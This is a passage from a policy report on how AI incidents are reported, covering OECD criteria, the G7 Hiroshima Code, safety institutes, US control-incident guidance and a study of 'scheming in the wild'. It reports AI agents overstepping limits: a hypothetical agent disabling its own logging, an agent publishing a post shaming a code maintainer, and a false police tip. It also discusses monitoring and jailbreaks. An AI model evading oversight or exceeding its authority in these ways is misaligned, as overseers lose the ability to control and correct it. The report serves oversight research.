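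Sidhu and colleagues also drafted their own template, which would fill several of the gaps. It has separate dates for when the incident began, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. An incident number links the first report to later ones, so a company can report early and explain the cause once it understands it. The OECD's criteria have no way to link an update to an earlier report.

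Their template makes the model's name and version mandatory, which would help with the logging agent, but the victim of the Brad Pitt fraud could only write "unknown" in those fields. A single form for victims and developers will either require details that victims don't have or omit details that developers could provide. The OECD chose a form that anyone can complete. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want further guidelines to obtain causes and other details from those with "privileged access", which here means the developer.

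### A format without a recipient

The framework specifies what a report should contain, in 29 fields. It doesn't name an authority to receive reports, set a deadline for sending them or require anyone to write one. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists the framework as active and non-binding.

The obvious place to send a report is the OECD's own monitor. Perset and colleagues planned to let people submit new incidents to it and add to existing entries, partly to test the form on real cases. On 2 December 2026, 21 months after publication, the OECD still described this process as "currently being developed" and gave no launch date. There is no sign that it has opened since.

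The OECD already uses parts of the form in its incident monitor. By September 2026, visitors could filter incidents by business function, task and level of autonomy, with options almost identical to those on the form. A language model assigns these labels from news articles, so for now the OECD mostly uses the form to organise news reports.

There is a good case for opening reporting to everyone else. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If companies' systems miss that many failures, users and staff probably know of others that have never reached the press.

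But somebody would have to check what they send in. Perset and colleagues want submissions to meet quality standards and suggest learning from how the AI Incident Database vets the reports it receives. They don't say who would do this work at the OECD, whose monitor runs without human editors. Even a well-run process would probably receive few reports of frontier failures if they all went straight into a public database, since the developers with the best evidence would have the most to lose.

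### Who has adopted the criteria

No government appears to have made the 29 criteria its official reporting form. The OECD's catalogue entry lists no participating countries or organisations, but perhaps nobody filled in those fields.

The EU has come closest. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that its approach to high-risk AI systems "seeks alignment" with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework, but the resulting template is still quite different from the OECD's form. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU template identifies a product by details such as its serial number and software version and leaves the definitive cause to a final report, while the OECD's form has categories for the cause from the start. In August 2026 Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft.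 According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the Commission's separate template for the most powerful general-purpose models follows the EU's own code of practice.

India has written its own format. In April 2026 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (2026), part of India's Department of Telecommunications, gave official status to a standard for AI incident databases in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. The standard's title closely matches that of *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a proposal by Agarwal and Nene (2025), and Agarwal works at the centre.

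Agarwal and Nene propose 30 fields. The database would redact four of them, which hold details about the submitter and the source. They chose the fields after finding that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public collection, recorded the version of an AI application, the severity of an incident or its cause. The OECD's form also covers most of this information, but it has several questions about the cause where Agarwal and Nene have one field.

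Their main addition is a classification for infrastructure that records which part of a network failed, such as a telephone exchange, a base station, a cloud service or a smart meter. It rates severity by the scale of the disruption, with a brief slowdown as low, a regional outage as moderate and a major nationwide outage as critical. This is far more useful to an engineer comparing two power cuts than the OECD's choice between "incident" and "serious incident".

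Their schema would be less useful to a frontier developer. It has no fields for autonomy, interactions between AI systems or steps to reproduce the incident. The listed causes of failure are misconfiguration, missed maintenance problems, security weaknesses and human error, so the logging agent's case would not clearly fit here either.

Agarwal and Nene also disagree with the OECD about what belongs in a database, so people can use the same form and still count different events. They doubt that a lawsuit over OpenAI and Microsoft's use of copyrighted material for training fits the OECD's definition of an incident, although that definition covers the development of AI and breaches of intellectual property law.

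More formats are being developed. India planned from the outset to promote its standard through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The ITU (2026) lists an Indian proposal from June to revise a draft recommendation on AI incident databases for broadband cable networks.

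Two standards bodies are also working on incident reporting. ISO/IEC (2025) registered a project on data elements for incident reports, but it covers only incidents "that have occurred", which seems to exclude hazards. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, specifies another common format.

In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. It would start with shared incident categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*. The OECD had already published such categories in February 2025.

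### The experts behind the form

The people who oversaw the OECD's work came from some of the bodies that would need to adopt it. While Perset and colleagues wrote the framework, the expert group on AI incidents had four co-chairs: Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called) and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research centre in Slovenia.

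An official who works on both an international form and a national one can notice early where their wording will clash. Orssich's role may be one reason the Commission refers to the OECD's framework in its guidance, though there is no direct evidence of that.

The experts who contributed to the OECD's framework can't make commitments for their employers. Two of them were from India, but India later endorsed a different schema. NIST provided a co-chair, but the OECD's form has no counterpart to the "control incident" that NIST helped define in October 2026. A Commission official's seat on the same committee doesn't entitle them to show the other members a company's confidential report.

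Frontier model developers had a smaller part in the work. Perset and colleagues thank a business advisory body and experts from Microsoft, IBM and the sports retailer Decathlon, but name nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

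## The incident pledges in the G7 Hiroshima Code

In October 2023 the G7 made its own request about incidents directly to the organisations that build advanced AI. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code) lists 11 actions, from testing models before release to labelling AI-generated content. Two of the actions concern incidents. Developers should look for failures after release and tell others about them.

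The G7 meant the voluntary Code to guide developers while governments worked out more lasting rules, and promised to review and update it.

### What the two actions ask for

Under Action 2, developers should "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment". This is post-deployment monitoring, or watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release. The G7 encourages developers to help outsiders report problems, for instance by paying bounties to people who find weaknesses. It also encourages them to record reported incidents and fix the underlying faults. A developer could do all of this without telling any government or the public that an incident had happened.

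In Action 4, the G7 asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation reports, safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities (whether or not the developer intended them) and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also report relevant information to the public and share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property.

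Both actions leave the main decisions to the developer. The G7 names no office to receive reports, so a company can claim to follow Action 4 whether it publishes a full account or briefs two competitors in confidence. There is no deadline, so a company can "work towards" reporting for years. In Action 2, the words "where appropriate" apply to incidents but not to vulnerabilities, which makes the pledge weaker for problems that have already happened than for weaknesses that might cause them.

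The Code also doesn't define an incident, and the OECD didn't publish its own definition until seven months later. OpenAI complained of a similar gap in 2026, after its agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. It said neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed an EU code with reporting deadlines, but accepts that the wiki posts don't fit cleanly into any of that code's categories.

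The Hiroshima Code would give little more guidance to the developer of the hypothetical agent that switched off its own logging. The company had not released the model, so Action 2 applies only if letting staff use a model counts as deployment. Action 4 covers a system's whole life, and an agent's ability to remove a human control looks like a dangerous unintended capability. The wording about getting around safeguards is less helpful, because the G7 refers to attempts by "AI actors", a term the OECD uses for people and organisations, not software. The company could tell its competitors, a safety institute or the public, but it could also decide that sharing was not appropriate and still say that it followed the Code.

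The G7 kept the wording loose because it wrote the Code for universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies, and because it let each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. Naming an authority or a deadline would have required members to agree on rules they had not yet passed at home.

### How the OECD monitors the Code

In the Code, the G7 also promised to propose ways of monitoring how organisations apply it. The G7 gave this job to the OECD in 2024, during Italy's presidency, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025.

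The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire in which an organisation describes its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. It is easy to confuse with the OECD's 29-criteria form, which came out in the same month but is for describing a single event.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. An early yes-or-no question is whether the organisation uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. Later questions cover whether outsiders can report incidents to the organisation, how it deals with them, whether it records the steps it takes, and whether it shares information about incidents with others and the public.

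An organisation can answer all of these questions without saying whether it has ever had an incident. None of them covers how many incidents there were, which authorities heard about them or how long that took.

For the first version, the OECD checked that each organisation came from an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had supplied working links. It could ask for more information that it would not publish, but it did not assess whether the answers were true.

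The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in May 2026. The OECD's introduction to the new version, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, lists incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects of the questions. *Inside AI risk management*, also from the OECD, explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. This is an improvement, but readers still can't count incidents this way.

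Under the new rules, the OECD also tells organisations to leave confidential and proprietary information out of their reports, which it does not review, verify or redact before publishing. Omitting this information is sensible for a public website, but it excludes much of the evidence that would explain a frontier model's failure, such as internal logs.

### What the developers answered

Anthropic and OpenAI each published their first *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* on 15 April 2025. The table summarises their answers on incidents.

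| Subject of the question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Using incident reports to identify risks | Yes | Yes |
| Letting outsiders report problems | Refers to its Transparency Hub | A disclosure policy, a feedback form on model behaviour and a bug bounty |
| Dealing with incidents and risks | Refers to the Hub | Staff record each identified risk, give it an owner and track it until they resolve it |
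| Recording the steps taken | Refers to the Hub | Investigation logs and reviews that cover root causes and corrective actions |
| Sharing information with others | Refers to the Hub | Direct contact with customers and partners, coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities, occasional public posts |
| Telling stakeholders and the public about incidents | Refers to the Hub and to its agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum | Yes, "when appropriate", including disclosures to regulators where the law requires them |

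Neither company names an incident in any of these answers. OpenAI comes closest in its reply to a different question, about sharing research and best practices, where it links to five of its reports on the misuse of its models, including one on a covert Iranian influence operation. The reports describe real events in which people misused a model, not ones in which a model went beyond its instructions.

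In its answers, OpenAI says that it investigates the root causes of significant incidents and writes up the lessons. Other developers would most want to read those write-ups, but OpenAI says it shares them with "relevant internal teams".

Anthropic's answers mostly refer readers to its Transparency Hub. The *Voluntary Commitments* page there lists the company's practices and the outside commitments they relate to, including the Hiroshima Code. This saves Anthropic from writing everything twice, but the company can revise the page at any time, so it may no longer show what Anthropic was saying in April 2025.

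Google filed a report in the same month. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. It did find a statement that the company would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company would then be warning governments about what a model could do, not reporting an incident that had already happened.

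Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied 24 of the first-round reports and found similar habits among developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Some relied heavily on their own published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice. Others gave short answers with external links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail even though they have the staff to provide more.

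They partly blame the questions. Many were worded "Does your organization do X?", which produces a yes and a general description. For example, a company can answer such a question as written by saying it shares incident information "when appropriate".

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which compares approaches to risk management, transparency and governance in the first 20 reports. In announcing it, the OECD (2025) emphasised that methods such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail, were growing more sophisticated. The analysis could describe how organisations said they handled incidents, but it could not count the incidents because the questionnaire did not ask for a number.

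The OECD's posts on version 2.0 have the same limit. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, came out on 1 December 2026 and covers a subject close to that year's failures. Of 31 organisations that had filed reports, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of these say they have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools a model can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to, as well as the model itself.

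An assessment of that broader kind might have caught the problem with the hypothetical logging agent, because somebody would have checked whether the agent had permission to change the logs. The finding therefore shows how companies prepare, but not whether an agent has switched off a control at any of the 26, or whom that company told.

### Is the questionnaire worth having?

The OECD estimated that the first version of the questionnaire would take three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could gather the information. Companies that already comply with EU rules can also reuse much of their work. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two guest writers, describes a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements in the EU regime. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or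 partially with the EU's requirements, which is just under half of the whole questionnaire.

Participation is also wide. Organisations filed 25 reports in the first round and another 31 between June and September 2026. Nine of those 31 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no reports in the first round. The participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

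This breadth may spread good habits among organisations that use AI, but it adds little to knowledge of frontier failures, because few of the participants build frontier models. Some frontier developers have not taken part. Neither Meta nor xAI appears in the list of first-round reports that Bogen and colleagues compiled. The French developer Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to complete the new version, but the OECD's public list had no report from Mistral when the latest entry was added on 19 November.

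Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, supports the framework partly because a common format makes it easier to compare companies' practices. But the first reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Few organisations gave figures that would let a reader judge whether a practice worked, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do.

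The tick-boxes should help with some of this, but companies may not want the comparison to go much further. Bogen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to scoring or ranking the reports. A company that suspects its practices are weaker than its competitors' has good reason to prefer long written answers.

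The strongest argument for the questionnaire may be its effect inside an organisation. Bogen and colleagues found that filling it in can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its policies. A company with no procedure for telling outsiders about an incident will discover this when it reaches the question. This benefit is modest but doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. Few people may be reading the reports, since about half of the respondents to their survey of the AI community had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

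The questionnaire is a weak check on Action 4. It can show that a company has a procedure for sharing incidents, but not that the company has ever used it. It would be a much better check if it also asked how many incidents the company had reported to a public authority in the past year, and how long after discovery it had reported each one. Companies could answer without disclosing technical details, and a company that had reported nothing would have to say so.

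### The G7 ministers in May 2026

The G7's digital ministers could have tightened the pledge when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they commended the revised framework and called it a key platform for making approaches to AI risk assessment, reporting and mitigation more coherent. They did not mention AI incidents, and "reporting" here means reporting on risks and practices.

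The risks the ministers listed were design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse by malicious actors, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological capabilities. An agent that goes beyond its instructions could perhaps count as a design flaw, but the ministers did not discuss this.

They also announced talks about making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The talks would include the OECD, members of the international network of government safety institutes (the Network) and others. Because risk assessment is about possible failures, the talks could easily leave out incidents that have already happened. That would be a pity, because incidents are a good test of an assessment. If a developer had judged it very unlikely that an agent would disable its own logging, and an agent then did so, every company using the same method would have reason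 to reconsider its results.

The ministers' silence is easier to excuse because they met before Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police and before most of the year's other failures became public.

The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version of the framework, and it invited them to update their reports once a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had submitted new reports by 2 October, when the OECD published them. The OECD first asked for submissions to its next analysis by 1 September, but by late November it was promising to include reports that arrived by 15 January 2027. The analysis will therefore appear in 2027, when the United States holds the G7 presidency.

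Yearly reporting suits policies, which change slowly, but is far too slow for incidents. The OECD lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter of 2026, and the company detected the false police tip in late September. Even if the questionnaire had asked about particular events, this one would probably have had to wait for the company's 2027 update.

### Sharing among the companies

The part of Action 4 on sharing within the industry already has a working version. The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate since its founding to set up secure channels for members to exchange information, and its members' March 2025 agreement provides one. This agreement was the only specific arrangement Anthropic named when it explained in the questionnaire how it shares information about incidents.

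Judging by the Forum's examples, members might tell one another about things like jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a developer's training data.

Suppose an engineer at one company finds a jailbreak that probably works on several companies' models. A public report could teach attackers how to use it, and a report to a government might take weeks to reach the other developers. The engineer's company can instead use the Forum to give the full details to people who can fix the problem. A closed channel among competitors is probably better for this sort of information than anything the OECD or a regulator could offer.

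The agreement covers only part of what the G7 asked for. Action 4 also includes governments, civil society and academia, but the agreement is between the Forum's member firms and leaves out other developers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works, because the Forum's slides contain no figures on how often members use it or what they have fixed as a result.

Another limit is that the Forum says it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", which it leaves to companies and regulators. One of its recommendations to governments is to avoid reporting deadlines that are too short for a thorough analysis. This is a fair concern, since a company may need weeks to work out why an agent misbehaved. But the notice of an incident can be separate from the explanation, as it is in the template by Sidhu and colleagues.

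Voluntary sharing can produce useful knowledge. GovAI credits some of the investigations after the 2026 incidents with concrete lessons about building safer systems, although their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. Under the Forum's arrangement, as under the Hiroshima Code, the company that had the incident decides what to investigate and whom to tell. It can warn all the Forum's other members about a failure without telling the governments that wrote the Code.

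## Safety institutes and incidents after release

Through safety institutes, governments can test AI models themselves instead of waiting for companies to describe failures. The institutes have the technical staff to understand what they find, but their published plans are mostly about testing and much less about what to do after a model fails. The United States and the United Kingdom have done the most about incidents. American agencies have written guidance for companies, and the British institute has funded a project that counts reports of misbehaving AI.

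### What the Network took on

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the institutes' international body, since renamed, in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research into the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The statement does not cover incidents. Members planned to share research findings and the results of their own evaluations "as appropriate", so each institute could decide what to withhold.

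Outsiders had suggested a wider role for the institutes, but the founding members adopted none of these proposals in their statement. In the OECD's *Safer together*, a writer from the think tank The Future Society argued that the institutes could agree on protocols for exchanging data, evaluating models jointly and contacting one another in an emergency, so that they would be ready to respond when a failure crossed borders. The article also proposed that they work with the OECD to monitor incidents. More modestly, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) listed definitions of an AI incident among the things institutes could share at very low risk, which makes sense because a definition reveals nothing about any company's model.

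The Network later focused even more on measurement. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points that members agreed on, all about how to plan, run and report evaluations.

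The Network's joint tests have the same purpose. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Network describes the third test, which covered agents and included tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK AISI says the goal was to find better ways of testing agents, and it lists every Network member except the United States as a participant.

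In July 2026 the Network finished its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators running tests that software can grade, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Those tests matter most for the invented agent that switched off its own logging. Many models can change a setting, so the staff would want to know whether this one will do it unasked. Members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

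The European Commission is an unusual member because its AI Office can demand incident reports by law. The mission statement has no arrangement for passing such reports to the other members. The G7's planned talks with the Network may not produce one either, since they are about risk assessment.

### American guidance for companies

US work on incidents follows from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Raunak and Cihon quoted the relevant passages when they opened NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026. The plan calls for the government to add AI to its existing incident response procedures, so that a failing system does little damage to critical services. NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and equipment such as "fly-away kits", which response teams carry to a site. The quoted passages cover preparation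 for responding to incidents and include no request for companies to report their failures to the government.

More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The speakers on NIST's published agenda include the heads of the AI Incident Database and the Frontier Model Forum, and a researcher from Japan's safety institute.

Raunak and Cihon proposed that NIST handle their two categories of incident separately. It would update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems, and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focused on harm to national security and public safety. The main cybersecurity guidance is SP 800-61, a handbook for incident response teams. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the handbook to a 1991 document and notes that AI can play several roles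 in an incident, including as the target of an attack or a tool for deceiving people.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published the first substantial guidance after the workshop, a document on control incidents that sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
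| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

The agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data, from control incidents, which an AI system causes. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. But an agent can also cause a control incident without compromising any computer's security, for example by making payments or contacting outsiders without permission.

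They also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The logging agent's case would qualify if the agent had tried to switch off the logs but lacked permission. This definition is easier to apply than the OECD's "hazard" because the staff have to judge only how close the agent came to breaching a control, not what harm might have followed.

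Much of the agencies' advice on preparation would have helped with that agent. They advise developers to give an agent no more access than its task needs, tell it clearly what is off limits, and be able to cut it off quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch the one under test. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring because their staff had too much data to read.

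The advice on telling the government is weaker, because a company can adopt every technical measure and skip the ninth practice. The agencies have also been inconsistent about what counts as a control incident. Their definition includes incidents that stay inside the company, but when the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company relying on the announcement could decide that a failure confined to its own servers was not a control incident.

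Most of this guidance is for the period before release. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially for undeployed models and those with reduced safeguards, although the agencies add that it may also suit companies that deploy agents. In November, NIST still listed updating SP 800-61 as future work, along with collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

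### Britain's search for misbehaviour in the wild

The UK AISI studies loss of control partly through tests. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it measured how well models do AI research and copy themselves to other computers, using simplified versions of both tasks. Tests like these show what a model can do, but not how often models disobey their users. The report also has chapters on safeguards and AI's effects on society.

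To gather evidence of that, the institute funds the Loss of Control Observatory, which counts reported cases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how such monitoring can work. All three authors are at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and Mylius also built the tool that classifies incidents for the AI Incident Database.

The paper defines "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a model's developers or users. It also includes "scheming-related" cases, which might involve only misalignment or only concealment. The cases came from transcripts that users post online as screenshots or links to chatbot conversations.

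The researchers began with 3.39 million posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with words suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a chatbot link. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence on a scale up to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour better explained by scheming, or something close to it, than by an ordinary error. The researchers merged the 895 posts that scored 5 or more into 698 incidents by combining posts about the same event.

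Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3, so more complaints about AI can't explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents could explain it, since five times as many agents misbehaving at the same rate would produce five times as many incidents, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. The figures therefore don't show that any particular model became more likely to disobey.

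Most of the incidents were minor or uncertain. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for such a post.

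To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model therefore rates posts about as well as an expert, but neither can be sure that a screenshot is genuine. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and doubtful claims, and they accept that some false reports probably remain. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines, since a sudden cluster of reports is worth investigating even though any single report may be wrong.

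The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, so if the observatory counts in the same way, the number fell sharply in the spring before rising again.

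The OECD monitor picked up the July count from the press and filed it as *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). This single entry in the OECD's database covers more than 300 events that a project with British government funding had counted. Nothing suggests that the observatory sends its cases to the OECD directly.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues turned to social media because databases built on news tend to miss technical failures in which nobody dies, and can take days or months to add a case. Posts on X can reveal a problem within minutes, but only if a user sees the misbehaviour and shares it. The staff who discovered the logging agent would be unlikely to post their company's internal records on X. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the UK AISI has warned that capable agents could cause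 harm in internal research settings by exceeding their authority. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious cases, but neither it nor the institute that funds it can require them to.

### Other institutes

Japan AISI has written a framework for organisations that use AI. The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable, and argues that ordinary cybersecurity frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover systems when nobody can observe why they made a decision. An organisation that can't tell how far a failure has spread may shut down much more than it needs to. The framework therefore assesses a system by how well people can observe and contain it. According to Japan AISI's summary, the framework's intended readers include security teams, senior managers and policymakers. It should help a hospital manage its own AI failures, which is separate from reporting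 them to a government.

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of international research priorities, has sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem and on incident response. Canada and South Korea took part in the Network's tests of agents. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks.

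### How institutes learn of failures, and what they can pass on

An institute may hear of a failure from a company that has agreed to cooperate with it. It may also find one in its own tests, as the UK AISI did in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Otherwise, an institute's staff depend on the press and on researchers like those at the observatory.

Companies' promises to governments don't always cover failures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* noted that Anthropic had committed to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those the company calls ASL-2. Like Google DeepMind's promise, this commitment depends on what a model can do, not on whether it has failed. The institute found no information about a framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents.

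Confidentiality limits what an institute can do with its information. Adan and colleagues explain that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the results will go to other governments. Some results also concern national security, such as those that show how well a model can assist a cyberattack. An institute may also not want to share techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, because a rival country could use them.

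These concerns are especially serious for incidents. Suppose an institute finds that a model under test can get past a control that several companies use. The other institutes would benefit from knowing exactly how the model did it, but so would an attacker, and the developer may have allowed the test on condition that the details stayed private. The institute could safely warn the others that such a failure had occurred, but they might not be able to act on such a vague warning.

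Adan and colleagues suggested a secure system for exchanging technical information, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that helps national financial intelligence units share information securely. They also thought institutes might have to share methods for evaluating national security risks only with countries that already exchange intelligence.

A developer might be quicker to report a dangerous capability than a failure. If it found during testing that an unreleased model could break widely used encryption, it would have good reason to tell its government early and in confidence, because the weakness would affect everyone and people would need time to prepare. The government might then brief a close ally through their security agencies, without involving either country's safety institute. A company whose agent has switched off its own logging has much less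 to gain from reporting it.

### Measurement or investigation

The Network's members have mostly kept to measurement, and there is a good case for that. Companies let institutes test unreleased models partly to learn about weaknesses in private. If an institute could also open investigations, a company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer its engineers gave, and the institute might lose the access that makes it useful. An institute could also end up investigating its own work, since the UK AISI designed the July test in which agents misbehaved.

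Investigating an AI incident requires people who understand how the models behave, and safety institutes employ such people. Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know how to trace a break-in, but they may have less experience of working out why a model attempted one.

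Others want the government to have a formal role. Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), from the NIST workshop, proposed a compulsory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that could be investigated. Engineers and whistleblowers could also report anonymously. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then obtain the information it needed to investigate, and could require other providers to act to prevent similar threats.

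Incidents are useful even to an institute that only wants to measure models. The Network's members want evaluation results to hold outside the laboratory, and real failures are among the best ways to check this. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that some experiments are very unlike real deployments. If an agent showed no tendency to interfere with monitoring in an institute's test but later disabled its logs while deployed at a company, the institute would have a strong reason to doubt its test. To find the flaw, it would need the company's records of what the agent did.

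A safety institute would not need the power to demand records if a regulator had that power and passed the records on. Companies could still speak freely to the institute if it never gave the regulator anything they had shared voluntarily. This separation would be hard to maintain after a serious accident, when ministers would want to know everything the institute had seen.

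## Reports required by the EU AI Act and by US states

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require AI developers to report certain failures to a public authority. The EU requirement has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's starts in January 2027. Companies that fail to report under these laws risk a fine, whereas their cooperation with safety institutes is voluntary.

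Whether a company has to report a failure depends mostly on how the law defines an incident. The EU AI Act and California law can differ on whether a company must report a frontier model's misbehavior when nobody is hurt.

### What the AI Act counts as serious

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

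- somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
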